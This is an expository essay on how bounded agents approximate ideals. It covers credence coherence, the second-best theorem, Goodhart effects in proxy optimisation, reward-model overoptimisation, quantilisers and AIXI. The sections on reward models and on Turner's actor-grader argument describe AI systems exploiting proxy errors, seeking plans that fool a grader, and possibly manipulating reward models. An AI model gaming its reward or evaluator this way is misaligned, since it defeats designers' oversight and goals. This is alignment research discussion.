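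De Bona and Staffel show how an agent can lose money by not rescaling her credences. Suppose her credence that a train will run is 0.8, and her credence that it will run and be late is 0.4. If she learns that it is running, she should raise her credence that it will be late to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, but she plans to leave it at 0.4. A bookmaker who knows this sells her a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if the train runs late, and another for $0.08 that pays $0.40 if it doesn't run at all. If the train doesn't run, she gets back $0.40 of her $0.48. If it runs, he pays her $0.40 for a promise to pay him $1 if it is late, which cancels out her first ticket. She loses $0.08 in either case, although her original credences were coherent.

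They propose that an agent should plan updates that add as little as possible to her greatest sure loss, and call this tolerant conditionalization. For coherent agents, it gives the usual rule. In their example, Jane and Clara each have a credence of 0.4 that the train will run late, 0.4 that it will run on time, 0.9 that it will run and 0.1 that it won't. The first two should add up to the third, so both women are 0.1 from coherence. If the train runs, Jane plans to divide her credence equally between late and on time, and Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both will then be coherent, but only Jane's plan fits her earlier opinions. She could become coherent by raising each 0.4 to 0.45, a total change of 0.1, and her plan follows from those credences. Clara's plan exposes her to a larger sure loss. The proposal provides the new rule Babic called for, but it only evaluates finished plans and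 doesn't provide a way for a bounded agent to find a good one.

Learning can also leave an agent with no ideal counterpart to be compared with. In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust imagines someone who discovers that she made a well-known mistake in a psychology experiment. After reading a description of a politically active woman called Linda, she judged "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". She now knows that she reasons badly about probability, and sensibly relies more on other people. To measure how far she is from ideal, we would compare her with an ideal agent who has the same knowledge. But no ideal agent can know that it reasons badly, because ideal agents reason well. Daoust accepts that distance from coherence avoids this problem, since the probability axioms are the same whatever the agent knows. The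 problem affects ideals about how agents should respond to their evidence.

### Accurate methods that produce incoherent results

Even if coherent credences are better, the methods of thinking that produce them may be worse. Thorstad's *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of a buyer choosing between three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
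| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheaper car, and looks at safety only to break ties, will have perfectly consistent preferences. She will also give up one and a half stars of safety rating to save $400. An obvious improvement is to ignore price differences of less than $1,000 and decide those cases on safety. She then prefers car A to car B and car B to car C, because each is safer than the next and the price differences are under $1,000. But she prefers C to A, because C is $1,200 cheaper. Her preferences are now circular, although her individual choices are more sensible.

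Thorstad finds the same pattern in judgements of fact. To guess which of two cities is larger, people can go through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and stop at the first that favours one city. This works surprisingly well, but it lets one clue outweigh all the others. A more careful rule is to continue until one city is two clues ahead. With some combinations of clues, people who follow this rule will rank one city above a second in size and the second above a third, but the third above the first.

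As Thorstad explains, this is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorems, because the theorems compare finished credences while he compares the methods that produce them. A buyer with circular preferences could improve them if she noticed the circle and had time to fix it. But noticing and fixing it take effort, which a bounded agent might put to better use by reading another safety report.

Thorstad argues from plausible cases and has not measured how much more accurate the careful rule is. He claims only that the trade-off is common. A defender of coherence could reply that an agent should choose an accurate method first and then apply it as coherently as possible. Thorstad does not generally object to this, but he doubts that coherence should take priority over everything else even after the agent has chosen its method.

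### The second-best theorem

A more general objection to the approximation thesis comes from economics. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's story of Professor Procrastinate illustrates it. An editor invites the professor to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining so that someone else can write it is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0.

The ideal professor accepts and writes. But suppose the real one will never get round to writing. If he accepts, he does one of the two things the ideal professor does, and the result is worth 0. If he declines, he does neither, and the result is worth 5. Resembling the ideal in more respects makes the result worse here, because accepting is valuable only if he also writes.

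Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a precise version in 1956. Let F be a quantity to be maximised, such as welfare, and let G = 0 be a constraint on the variables x₁ to xₙ that determine it. At the best point,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i from 1 to n − 1

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change as xᵢ changes. In an economy, these conditions might describe how each market has to work. If something prevents one condition from holding, the best remaining point may violate the others as well. Making one more market competitive can therefore reduce welfare when another market is stuck with a monopoly.

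Something similar can happen to Carol. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and she can't change her credence of 0.6 that it will rain, but she can change her credence that it won't. If she sets that credence to 0.4, she will be coherent, with an average score of 0.52. If she sets it to 0.5, she will be incoherent, but her average score will improve to 0.51. Coherence would protect her from a sure loss of $0.10 but make her credences less accurate. De Bona and Staffel's result still holds, because the path they recommend changes both credences, and Carol can change only one.

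Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, asked when the theorem itself, rather than a story with the same moral, applies to beliefs. He gives four conditions:

- There is some quantity to maximise or minimise.
- It is subject to an initial constraint.
- Both depend on at least three continuous variables.
- The variables interact, so that the agent can't find the best value of each one separately.

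The usual Bayesian requirements don't fit these conditions, because an agent either meets them or doesn't, and Bayesians generally assume that nothing constrains an ideal agent's credences. Measures of distance from the ideal fit better. In Daoust's example, Anna has credences a in A, b in B and c in not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that there is a 50% chance that both are true. Ideally, then, ab = 0.5 and b + c = 1, and her distance from the ideal is

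(ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²

Daoust supposes that Anna's psychology ties her credences a, b and c together so that ab + bc + ca always equals 1, where b and c are her credences in B and not-B. She can still reach the ideal, with credences of about 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352. He then adds a constraint that rules this out. The closest she can now get is 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, about 0.020 from the ideal, and her credences in B and not-B add up to only 0.936. If she made them add up to 1 under the same constraints, her distance from the ideal would rise to about 0.025.

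The example proves that second-best problems can arise for credences. It doesn't show how often they do, because Daoust chose the constraints for convenience and not from evidence about how people think. The limits that matter most for bounded agents are those on time and memory. These restrict the mental operations an agent can perform rather than the credences she can hold, and Daoust acknowledges that the theorem fits them poorly.

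Hammerton and Patra argue in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* that some philosophers have overextended the theorem by writing as if the second-best option must differ from the ideal in every respect. Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that it may. The theorem also requires smooth functions, so it doesn't directly apply to yes-or-no choices like the professor's. And it fails when each variable contributes separately to the total. For example, a patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should use the eye drops even if the pharmacy has run out of ankle cream. But when treatments interact, as when one pill treats her heart and another controls the first pill's side effects, taking only one of them may be a bad idea.

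They defend reasoning by approximation as a fallible guide. A buyer who ranks gold jewellery by weight will usually get the order of prices roughly right, though fine craftsmanship will sometimes make a lighter piece more expensive. The method is reliable to the extent that each feature adds value independently and more of it is always better. Daoust agrees that approximation is safe when the features are separable. The features of a coherent agent often aren't, because coherence is a relation between credences, and the right value for one depends on the others. The second-best theorem is much less of a problem for an agent who can adjust all the relevant credences together than for one who can't change some of them.

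### Coherence in language models

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from gifts of money to world events, and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

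Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a gap in utility into a probability. No gap gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root on the bottom line gives 84%.

This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. Their preferences also formed circles less often: random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, which it should equal under expected utility theory.

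Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values models express in surveys can change with the wording and format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent between the two outcomes. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove a bias, but it also removes one kind of inconsistency before they measure coherence. Consistent survey answers also don't establish that a model would act on the same preferences.

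*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, seems to point the other way. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as

variance/(bias² + variance)

A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes are completely scattered scores 1. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues suggested that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

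Critics on the forum LessWrong thought this conclusion went beyond the mixed results. Incoherence is also measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.01 to 0.005, its total error drops by 85%, but its incoherence rises from 10% to 33%. Long reasoning may also be a sign of a hard question rather than a cause of scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

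The two papers can both be right, because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's average choices fit together, and Hägele and colleagues tested whether its mistakes repeat. Both used models released in 2025 or earlier, and neither tested whether a model's credences obey the probability axioms. Suppose a model gave Carol's answers every time, 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Its answers would have no variance, but a bookmaker could still take $0.20 from it whatever the weather.

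## Maximising a goal that is only nearly right

An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still have the wrong goals. The ideal agent avoids this because it knows its utility function exactly, and it takes the best of all available actions. Designers of real agents have to supply a proxy, a score that roughly tracks what they want, either written by hand or predicted by a program trained on examples. If they replace the exact utility function with a proxy and change nothing else, the agent will search all its options for the highest score. As in Nau's game trees, some of the highest-scoring options will rank there only because of errors in the scoring.

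### The best of n options

Suppose that each option has a true value V, and that its proxy score is

U = V + X

where X is an error unrelated to V. Both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent examines n randomly chosen options and takes the one with the highest score.

With n = 1 the error averages 0, so the proxy does no harm. With n = 100 the winner's score averages 3.55, of which half is error and half, 1.77, is true value. An agent that chose by true value would average 2.51. A wider search increases the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but the true value also keeps rising, so a designer who could run a larger search would still want to.

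Now let the error follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This curve is also bell-shaped, but it has heavy tails, which means that extreme values are much less rare than under a normal distribution. The chance of an error greater than x is about 1.1/x³ when x is large, so an error above 20 is only eight times rarer than an error above 10. The winner's average true value changes as follows:

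| Options examined | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.16 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the agent does best with about 20 options. Given enough options, its choice is hardly better than a random one. The t-distribution's larger standard deviation (1.73) doesn't explain this, because with normal errors of that size the average true value of the agent's choice would still rise with more options, from 1.25 at n = 100 to 1.62 at n = 1,000.

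The difference comes from how options get high scores. If an option scores 6 and errors are normal, a true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6, because two moderately high draws are much more common than one extreme draw. With the heavy-tailed error, a true value of 0 with an error of 6 is instead about 8.5 times as likely as a true value of 3 with an error of 3. A very high score is then mainly evidence of a huge error, and the expected true value falls from 1.0 for an option that scores 3 to 0.41 for one that scores 10 and 0.04 for one that scores 100.

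This is a second-best problem, because taking the top-scoring option is no longer the right policy when the agent lacks the exact goal. An agent that knew both distributions could repair the policy by taking the option whose score is closest to 3.3, where the expected true value peaks. It would still be maximising expected utility, but treating the proxy as evidence about its goal instead of as the goal itself. However, it would need to know how often enormous errors occur, and a designer who has tested the proxy on a few hundred ordinary options has probably never seen one.

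### When selection stops working

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the agent chooses at random among all options that score at least t, and t then rises without limit. Write F̄(t) for the probability that a quantity exceeds t. The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, and that

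- V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖF̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

so the agent ends up with no more true value than if it had ignored the proxy. Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse. If the error's tail is so thin that F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) tends to 0, and V has a finite average but no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit. Normal errors meet this condition.

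The favourable result depends on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, but 0 otherwise. The error has light tails and averages 0 at every value of V. Yet almost every option with a very high score is a mediocre one with a large error, because excellent options have no error to raise their scores. They state that the expected true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because options with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but they are still right that selection eventually stops improving the true value.

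### Goals that leave something out

Errors also depend on true value when a proxy omits something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine that changes the world step by step to increase a proxy. A person's utility increases with every attribute of the world, such as the quality of people's conversations, but the proxy depends on only some of these attributes. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all keep rising together indefinitely.

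In their example, a website's designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement, because they find those easier to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 3 and the other two at 6.4, so utility is 18.8. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to a maximum of 20, when every attribute is 5. The machine continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are 0, which lowers utility to 14.1.

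The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below 0. The theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility and the constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Their main condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, fully optimising any continuous, increasing proxy that omits an attribute drives utility to u or below, for any choice of u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

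Compactness usually holds when each attribute matters less as it grows, or becomes harder to increase. It fails if people can always trade one attribute for another at a constant rate. For example, if two attributes must add up to 10 and utility is their sum, a machine could keep raising one and lowering the other forever, and utility would stay at 10. The theorem holds in both directions, so without compactness there is some incomplete proxy that a machine can optimise fully without driving utility below every level.

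Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relaxed the assumption that the proxy stays fixed. If the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly, a person can keep giving it new proxies made of the attributes that currently matter most, and each short step will be an improvement. If the machine can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, the process converges to the best possible state under mild conditions. This design keeps the maximiser but adds a supervisor who must notice problems in time and be able to correct the machine. Holding unmentioned attributes constant is hard because the designers may not know what those attributes are.

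*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however slight, allows some catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs a rather unnatural one, though, and natural proxies that satisfy a strong accuracy condition may well be safe. In a more ordinary example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its final goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent in a state that is useful only on the way to the goal. If each attempt takes 100 steps, including the wait, pursuing the goal earns about M/100 per step, so the agent scores higher on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state forever.

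### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores as a proxy for the person's preference. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well.

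In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as the proxy score rises. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used 90,000 of them to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

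They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and optimised models' answers. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised model is to give each of its answers than the original was. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

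R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold rewards fell more slowly.

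In the earlier example, where errors are normal and independent, the winner's true value is close to 0.93d at n = 10, 100 and 1,000, so it fits the formula with β = 0. Gao and colleagues likewise argued that errors of this kind make the gold reward lower than the proxy score but can't make it fall as d grows. They attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

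Developers often try to prevent the fall by penalising KL divergence during training. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence close to 0 and no gain in true value. In the t-distribution above, scores over 1,000 have a probability of about one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average score, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.013. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a much smaller KL divergence.

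Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores of realistic text looked roughly normal. They also searched for unusual text with very high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35, but they did not search all possible text. If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the results of Gao and colleagues, and Kwa and colleagues think the cause is probably errors that depend on true value.

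### What newer measurements add

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge answers, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences.

However, true reward doesn't always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible curves for a broad class of cases: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Several papers from 2026 try to use the tails of the scores to predict which will occur. For bounded rewards with independent errors, *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that the error's tail determines whether a larger n keeps helping, stops helping or returns the reward to its original average. On one benchmark,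 the signs of trouble appeared mostly in code generation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that accuracy can keep improving even with heavy-tailed scores, as long as correct answers have a heavier tail than wrong ones. This agrees with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which applies only when the error has the heavier tail.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers. Their theory limits the average gain to

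σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K should therefore grow like log(pM), which for best-of-n means increasing n roughly in proportion to the data. The returns are small. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

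The measured peaks fitted this square-root-of-log curve very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, though the difference was statistically significant for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have. Their theory also assumes an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but never lowers the true reward, so the falls that others have measured come from proxies that are worse than the best one the data would allow.

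Some remedies still choose by the proxy's score but allow for the highest scores being unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, first rises and then falls as the program chooses among more answers. Accuracy keeps rising when the program subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar answers from their scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) favours high scores strongly when the scores have light tails and more cautiously when they have heavy tails.

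### Quantilisers

Another approach limits the search instead of correcting the proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for quantilisers, agents that choose at random from the best few options instead of taking the best one. The announcement gives the example of a stock-trading program that is indifferent to whether it causes a market crash.

A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution P over actions, such as the trades that a competent human might make. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and draws one at random with the same relative chances as before. (Where several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to P.) An action above the cut-off has its probability multiplied by 1/q, and no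 action has it multiplied by more. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing action a, then

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be 0 but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)h(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause. If a human trader does $1 of unintended damage per trade on average, a quantiliser with q = 1% does at most $100. The proof makes no assumption about the proxy's errors, and the designers don't need to know what the harm would be.

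Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance that an action appears among n draws from P is at most nP(a), so expected harm is at most n times what it would be under P. The guarantee becomes useless only as n grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed example, a quantiliser that draws from the top 10% averages a true value of 0.92, while one that draws from the top 0.1% averages 0.29.

Quantilising limits an agent's capability. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 1% will choose it at most once in 10,000. A smaller q makes the plan more likely to be chosen but weakens the guarantee by the same factor. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If human decisions cause a catastrophe once in a million cases, a quantiliser with q = 0.1% could cause one in up to one in a thousand.

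Repeated choices weaken the bound. If an agent quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 10%, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰, which makes the bound almost useless for harms that depend on the whole sequence. Quantilising complete plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution over them.

### Should agents maximise over plans at all?

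Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should abandon maximisation over plans. He objected to any design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds and build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. An actor whose only goal is a high score is aiming for high predictions rather than diamonds. If some strange plan would make the grader mistakenly predict a vast number of diamonds, the actor has an incentive to find it. AIXI, the reward maximiser discussed in the next section, would search for such plans as thoroughly as possible.

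Turner argues that a better grader doesn't remove the conflict, because it would have to withstand every plan that a powerful actor could devise. He proposed agents whose values shape their thinking directly. A child who values hard work plans to work hard because of that value, without searching for the plan he would rate highest, so he has no wish to fool himself. Someone who wants to have fun would likewise reject a plan that merely tricked them into expecting fun. An imperfect value may also do less damage in such an agent. If an agent that values diamonds is too weakly inclined to include them in its plans, it will miss some opportunities, but it won't look for errors in its own judgement.

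Critics replied that the comparison was uneven, because Turner asked how designers could ever specify a good enough grader but assumed they could instil the right values. If training produces slightly wrong values, a capable agent will pursue those instead, and the conflict with its designers remains. They also objected that a thoughtful agent compares plans too. If it considers enough of them and picks the one it judges best, it starts to look like a grader and an actor in one.

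A partial answer to that objection is that a sensible agent would know its judgement can fail on strange plans and would avoid searching through all of them. The best-of-n example supports limiting the search, because an agent with heavy-tailed errors does better when it considers 20 options than 10,000. Turner's argument is therefore strong against designing agents to approximate exhaustive maximisation of a fixed, imperfect score. It is weaker as a case for his alternative, because nobody has a reliable method for giving an agent the intended values, and the alternative has no guarantee comparable to the quantiliser's.

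### Robustness to scale

Scott Garrabrant proposed a general test for designs like these, which he called robustness to scale. A design is robust if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when the system's abilities change. The test covers changes in three directions:

- **Scaling up:** the design doesn't rely on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Best-of-n with heavy-tailed errors fails, since it works at n = 20 and is nearly useless at n = 10,000.
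- **Scaling down:** the design doesn't rely on the system being perfect. A maximiser that is safe only with exactly the right utility function fails.
- **Relative scale:** the design doesn't rely on its parts being equally capable. An actor and grader may work well together until the actor becomes much better at finding mistakes than the grader is at avoiding them.

Garrabrant did not insist that every design pass. Developers might have to accept one that would fail at higher capability, but they should do so knowingly. The alignment company Conjecture at first saw little value in the second test, but *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) explains why the company came to take it more seriously. Others think developers can often check by experiment whether a component is good enough, which would make a guarantee for weaker versions unnecessary.

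To test whether a language model's size relative to the reward model matters, Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also warned that their formulas might not hold for models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

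## Universal induction and AIXI: removing the unlimited computation

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, described in 2000, sets aside the problem of a flawed proxy by assuming that the reward it receives from the environment after each action is the correct score. It starts with no knowledge of how the environment works, so it treats every computer program as a hypothesis. No real computer could do this, and researchers have since tried to find out how closely a computer with limited time can approximate AIXI.

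### Predicting with every program

Suppose a function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that 19¹⁶ functions fit these data, and that each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one in 19 of them. The data alone therefore can't favour 0. Past success with simple functions supports that guess only if we already assume that the next problem will resemble earlier ones.

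A learner therefore needs some preference among hypotheses before it sees any data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a preference for short programs. Choose a programming language, and let |p| be the length of program p in bits. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of symbols x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. This is roughly the chance that a computer would print x if we fed it random bits as its program. The probability that the next symbol is a, given x, is M(xa)/M(x).

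For example, suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs reproduce them. A 6-bit program repeats "01" forever, so it predicts a 0 next. A 9-bit program and a 10-bit program both predict a 1. The three programs have weights of 1/64, 1/512 and 1/1024, a ratio of 16:2:1, so the probability of a 0 is 16/19, or about 84%. If a 0 comes next, the two longer programs drop out.

The main guarantee follows from the form of the sum. Suppose that the data come from a process μ, possibly a random one, whose shortest program is K bits long. That program contributes to the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives to x. Taking logarithms,

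−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K

The left side is Solomonoff's total log loss. The loss on each prediction is 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and about 0.15 bits if it gave it 0.9. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is therefore at most K bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true process from the start, however long the sequence. A related bound limits the total expected squared error to about 0.69K. If K is 100, this is equivalent to giving a probability of 1/2 to at most 138 outcomes that were certain, and predicting all the others perfectly.

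Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts the common view that this justifies Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. The proof requires only that the true process has some positive weight. Other positive weights would give the same kind of guarantee with a different constant, so the preference for short programs isn't what makes the predictor reliable.

### Adding actions

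AIXI applies the same kind of prior to environments, programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. It discards or down-weights environments that fit its experience badly, and then plans. If h is everything that has happened so far, it chooses

the action a that maximises Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. The expectation averages over all the environments by their current weights.

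Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever B always gives 0 according to a 6-bit program, and always gives 1 according to an 8-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns a 20% probability to B always giving 1. With one pull left, B's expected reward is only 0.2, so AIXI pulls A. With ten pulls left, it tries B first. If B gives 1, AIXI keeps pulling it and collects 10 in total. If B gives 0, AIXI switches to A and collects 5.4 from the remaining nine pulls. The expected total is 6.32, compared with 6 from pulling A every time. AIXI therefore explores without a separate exploration rule, but only when it expects the information to add more reward than it gives up by exploring.

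Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, that no agent gets a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable environments, weighted by the prior. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't mean that AIXI does best in each environment. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that for every deterministic agent, including AIXI, there is an environment in which its expected reward keeps falling short of the best achievable by nearly a quarter of the full reward range, however long it has been learning. The design also assumes that AIXI is outside the environment it models, which is an assumption about structure rather than computing power.

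### Why no program can match the ideal

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can learn every computable pattern, though one that did would be enough for most purposes. In Sterkenburg's version of the proof, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it. At each step we run the predictor and write down the bit to which it assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the two are equal. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

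Solomonoff's predictor avoids this trap only because it is incomputable. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints x. The total never falls, but we never know how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x.

A prediction divides one such total by another, so successive estimates can go up or down. In the earlier example, suppose a slow 5-bit program finally prints 0101011. Its weight is 32 in the same units, so the probability of a 0 drops from 84% to 16/51, or 31%. The estimates eventually settle, but we can't tell when they have. Computer scientists call such a quantity limit-computable. Sterkenburg argues that this makes the ideal less accessible than it sounds, because anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation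 at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

How much does this cost? Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives a lower bound. For any fixed computable predictor, the KL divergence from the ideal over H symbols is at least

wH log₂(8/5) − 1

bits, where w is the ideal's weight on a sequence built to defeat that predictor. The gap therefore grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. It may do so extremely slowly, however. If the shortest program for the troublesome sequence has 100 bits, w is around 10⁻³⁰, and the bound says nothing useful about any sequence that a person will ever see. Putnam's argument rules out a computable predictor that is universal, but it leaves plenty of room for one that is very good.

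AIXI is harder to approximate than its predictor. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2018) that AIXI is not even limit-computable. The difficulty comes from having to choose the best action. If two actions are equally or almost equally good, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, and no procedure can reliably settle on the right one.

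Leike and Hutter also found that this problem disappears if the agent only has to come within ε of the best value. It can then keep its current choice until another looks better by, say, ε/2. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching. They proved that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable, even when it plans over an infinite future. Unlike Aaronson's agreement results, however, their result gives no limit on how long the calculation takes, so an engineer can't use it to work out how much a larger computer would help.

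### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually reply that the choice of language hardly matters in the long run. A program in one language can run in another through a translator, so lengths differ by at most the length of that translator. With enough data from any computable source, the predictions of two Solomonoff predictors that use different languages will almost certainly converge.

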